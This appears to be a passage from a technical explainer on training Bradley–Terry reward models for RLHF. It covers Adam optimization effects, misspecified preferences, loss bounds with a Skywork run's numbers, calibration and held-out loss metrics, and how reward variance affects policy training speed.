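An extreme case shows how this rescaling can change the target. If the running averages include only the latest gradient, a/√v is the gradient's sign. If we then train on one comparison at a time from the earlier pair, whose first response won nine of ten comparisons, nine of every ten steps raise the reward difference and one lowers it by the same amount. The difference therefore keeps growing past its maximum-likelihood value, log 9 ≈ 2.2. With a batch of 10,240 comparisons of this pair, the average gradient changes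 sign very close to log 9, so the difference stops growing near the right value. Long running averages also reduce this error.

If the weight decay in Wang and colleagues' run works as in AdamW, it has almost no effect. Each update then shrinks the parameters by a fraction 3 × 10⁻⁷ of their size, or about 0.05% over the 1,536 updates. Stopping after one pass probably limits overfitting far more.

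To check how far Adam departs from gradient descent, a developer can compute the gradient on a large separate sample and measure its angle to the actual update. If the update often points uphill, even the small-gradient guarantee doesn't apply. Sudden jumps in the loss after a calm period are another sign of departure, because with common settings (decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999), a large gradient after many tiny ones can move a parameter by about three times the learning rate.

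### When labellers do not follow the Bradley–Terry model

The bounds on the logistic loss do not assume that people follow the Bradley–Terry model. If they don't, training still approaches the reward with the lowest loss, but there is no true reward to recover. As the number of comparisons grows, training approaches the reward whose prediction errors are uncorrelated with the feature differences.

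The fitted reward can rank responses in an undesirable order. Suppose 70% of people value response A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 30% value A at 0 and B at 10, and the model cannot distinguish the groups. On average, B is worth 3.0 and A 0.7. If each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model with their own rewards, A wins 0.7 × 0.731, or about 51%, of comparisons. The fitted reward is therefore slightly higher for A, and more comparisons or training steps cannot change this order.

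*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof that when preferences depend on a context the learner does not observe, training on uniformly drawn pairs ranks the alternatives by Borda count, their average probability of winning, rather than by expected utility. The paper also reports that when pairs were drawn mostly from a model's own predictions, the order differed even from the Borda count in 107 of 153 conditions. The choice of pairs can therefore change the target of training when the model is misspecified.

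The Skywork team treats the Bradley–Terry model as a smooth approximation to preferences that are partly intransitive. It estimates that about a quarter of its comparisons are subjective. Human annotators without language-model tools matched the team's reference labels on 81% of objective comparisons and 76% of subjective ones.

When a single reward can't fit the preferences well, the training loss can stop falling well above the level that label noise explains. If each win rate in the earlier cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, is now 90%, equal scores are still the best fit and have a loss of 0.693, while the true probabilities have a loss of 0.325. Failed optimization can cause a similar plateau. To tell the two causes apart, a developer can train a second model that reads both responses together and predicts the winner without assigning rewards. If its held-out loss is clearly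 lower than the reward model's, forcing preferences into a single reward is a likely cause.

### The bound with the run's own numbers

The Skywork run does not set a radius W, so the value used here, W = 5, is a guess. With features rescaled to length 1, it allows reward differences of up to 10. The table gives the bounds for a linear reward after 2,539 updates.

| Assumptions | Guaranteed gap |
|---|---|
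| W = 5, tuned step size, basic bound | 0.20 |
| W = 5, step size 1/2, minibatch bound | 0.020 |
| W = 5, plain steps with the run's learning rate | 0.43 |
| W = 5, basic bound with 99% probability for one run | 1.40 |
| W = 25, tuned step size, basic bound | 0.99 |

For the third row, the hidden state has length 64, so rescaling it to length 1 multiplies the equivalent step size by 64². The learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ then becomes about 0.012.

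Training starts from a loss of about 0.693. If the lowest achievable loss is 0.4, the initial gap is 0.29, and only the bounds in the first two rows guarantee any improvement. Both apply to plain gradient steps on an output layer with frozen features. They show that one pass over 26 million comparisons can fit such a layer fairly well, but they give no guarantee for the network the team trained.

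The bound is also least informative early in training, when the real model was already good. In a preliminary run on 16 million comparisons, the 8-billion-parameter model surpassed the best earlier open reward model after 1.8% of the data, which is about 290,000 comparisons, or 28 updates in batches of 10,240. After 28 updates with W = 5, the basic bound is 1.9 and the minibatch bound is 1.8, both far above the initial loss.

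### What to report instead

Held-out loss is the most direct replacement for the bound, and accuracy cannot replace held-out loss. Suppose a model is right on 81.2% of held-out comparisons. Its average loss is 0.48 if its reward differences all have size 1.46, but 0.95 if they all have size 5, which is worse than giving every response the same reward.

The earlier calculation from repeated labels gives a reference level for this loss. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so under the same assumptions even a perfect model would have an average loss between 0.38 and 0.45 on such comparisons.

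A developer can also measure part of the optimization gap directly by freezing the trained features and fitting the output layer to convergence, which is a convex problem. The resulting drop in training loss is a lower bound on the whole network's optimization gap if the radius and other constraints stay the same.

A calibration check compares predicted probabilities with observed win rates, for example by testing whether responses predicted to win 90% of the time actually do. It should cover high-reward responses separately, because Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, cite evidence that calibration is poor for them. They also note that policy training produces responses unlike those in the comparisons. They repeated data collection, reward training and policy training for four rounds, with a larger reward model standing in for human labellers.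 Combining the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives, but some overoptimization remained. Developers should therefore test calibration on responses from the trained policy as well as on the original dataset.

Variation between runs shows how much a result depends on chance. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten independently trained reward models scored the same responses, and the median variance of their scores exceeded 3.81 in every dataset, which corresponds to a standard deviation of almost 2. But the logistic loss does not determine the overall level of rewards for a prompt, so some of this variation may have no effect on predicted preferences. The variance of the reward difference between two responses to the same prompt would be more informative. This difference would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 if the errors on the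 two responses were independent, but zero if the models differed only by a constant shift for each prompt.

Training settings also vary. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes 120 Bradley–Terry reward models trained from different base models, with learning rates between 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁵ and one to three passes over the data. One pass is common, but the paper cites several recent models that did well with two or more.

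### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can be a poor training signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, which measures how much the rewards differ among the responses a policy currently gives to a prompt. An accurate reward model can still have low variance, because accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, not on how far apart they are.

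A policy with a single parameter a chooses between two responses and picks the better one with probability p = σ(a). If the rewards differ by δ, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to a is p(1 − p)δ, and the reward variance is p(1 − p)δ². At p = 0.5, reducing δ from 1 to 0.1 lowers the gradient from 0.25 to 0.025, although the reward model still ranks the responses correctly.

Razin and colleagues prove that policy training needs time at least of order V^(−1/3) to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount, where V is the average reward variance under the initial policy. The bound holds for language models in general, with exact gradients and very small steps. They also prove that, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one.

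The main experiment used a published reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. The researchers relabeled the UltraFeedback comparisons with it and trained five reward models on 80% of the prompts. For each, they replaced a different share of the comparisons with pairs of responses from the initial policy. They made a sixth by compressing the differences between the true rewards without changing the order of the rewards. After putting all rewards on the same scale, they used each to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, in three runs of six passes.

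| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

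Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the true reward itself. After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was highest, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of which the researchers built to have low variance, so the exact values are uncertain.

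High variance also has risks. With longer training on a learned reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a second experiment with public reward models, one model had the highest variance for every initial policy. Training on it produced the largest gains in its own reward but not in true reward, because the model was inaccurate.

Developers can measure reward variance before policy training by scoring several responses per prompt from the policy they plan to train. The variance depends on the policy, so they cannot get it from a benchmark. They also need to put rewards on a common scale before comparing variances, since doubling every reward quadruples the variance without adding information about which responses people prefer.
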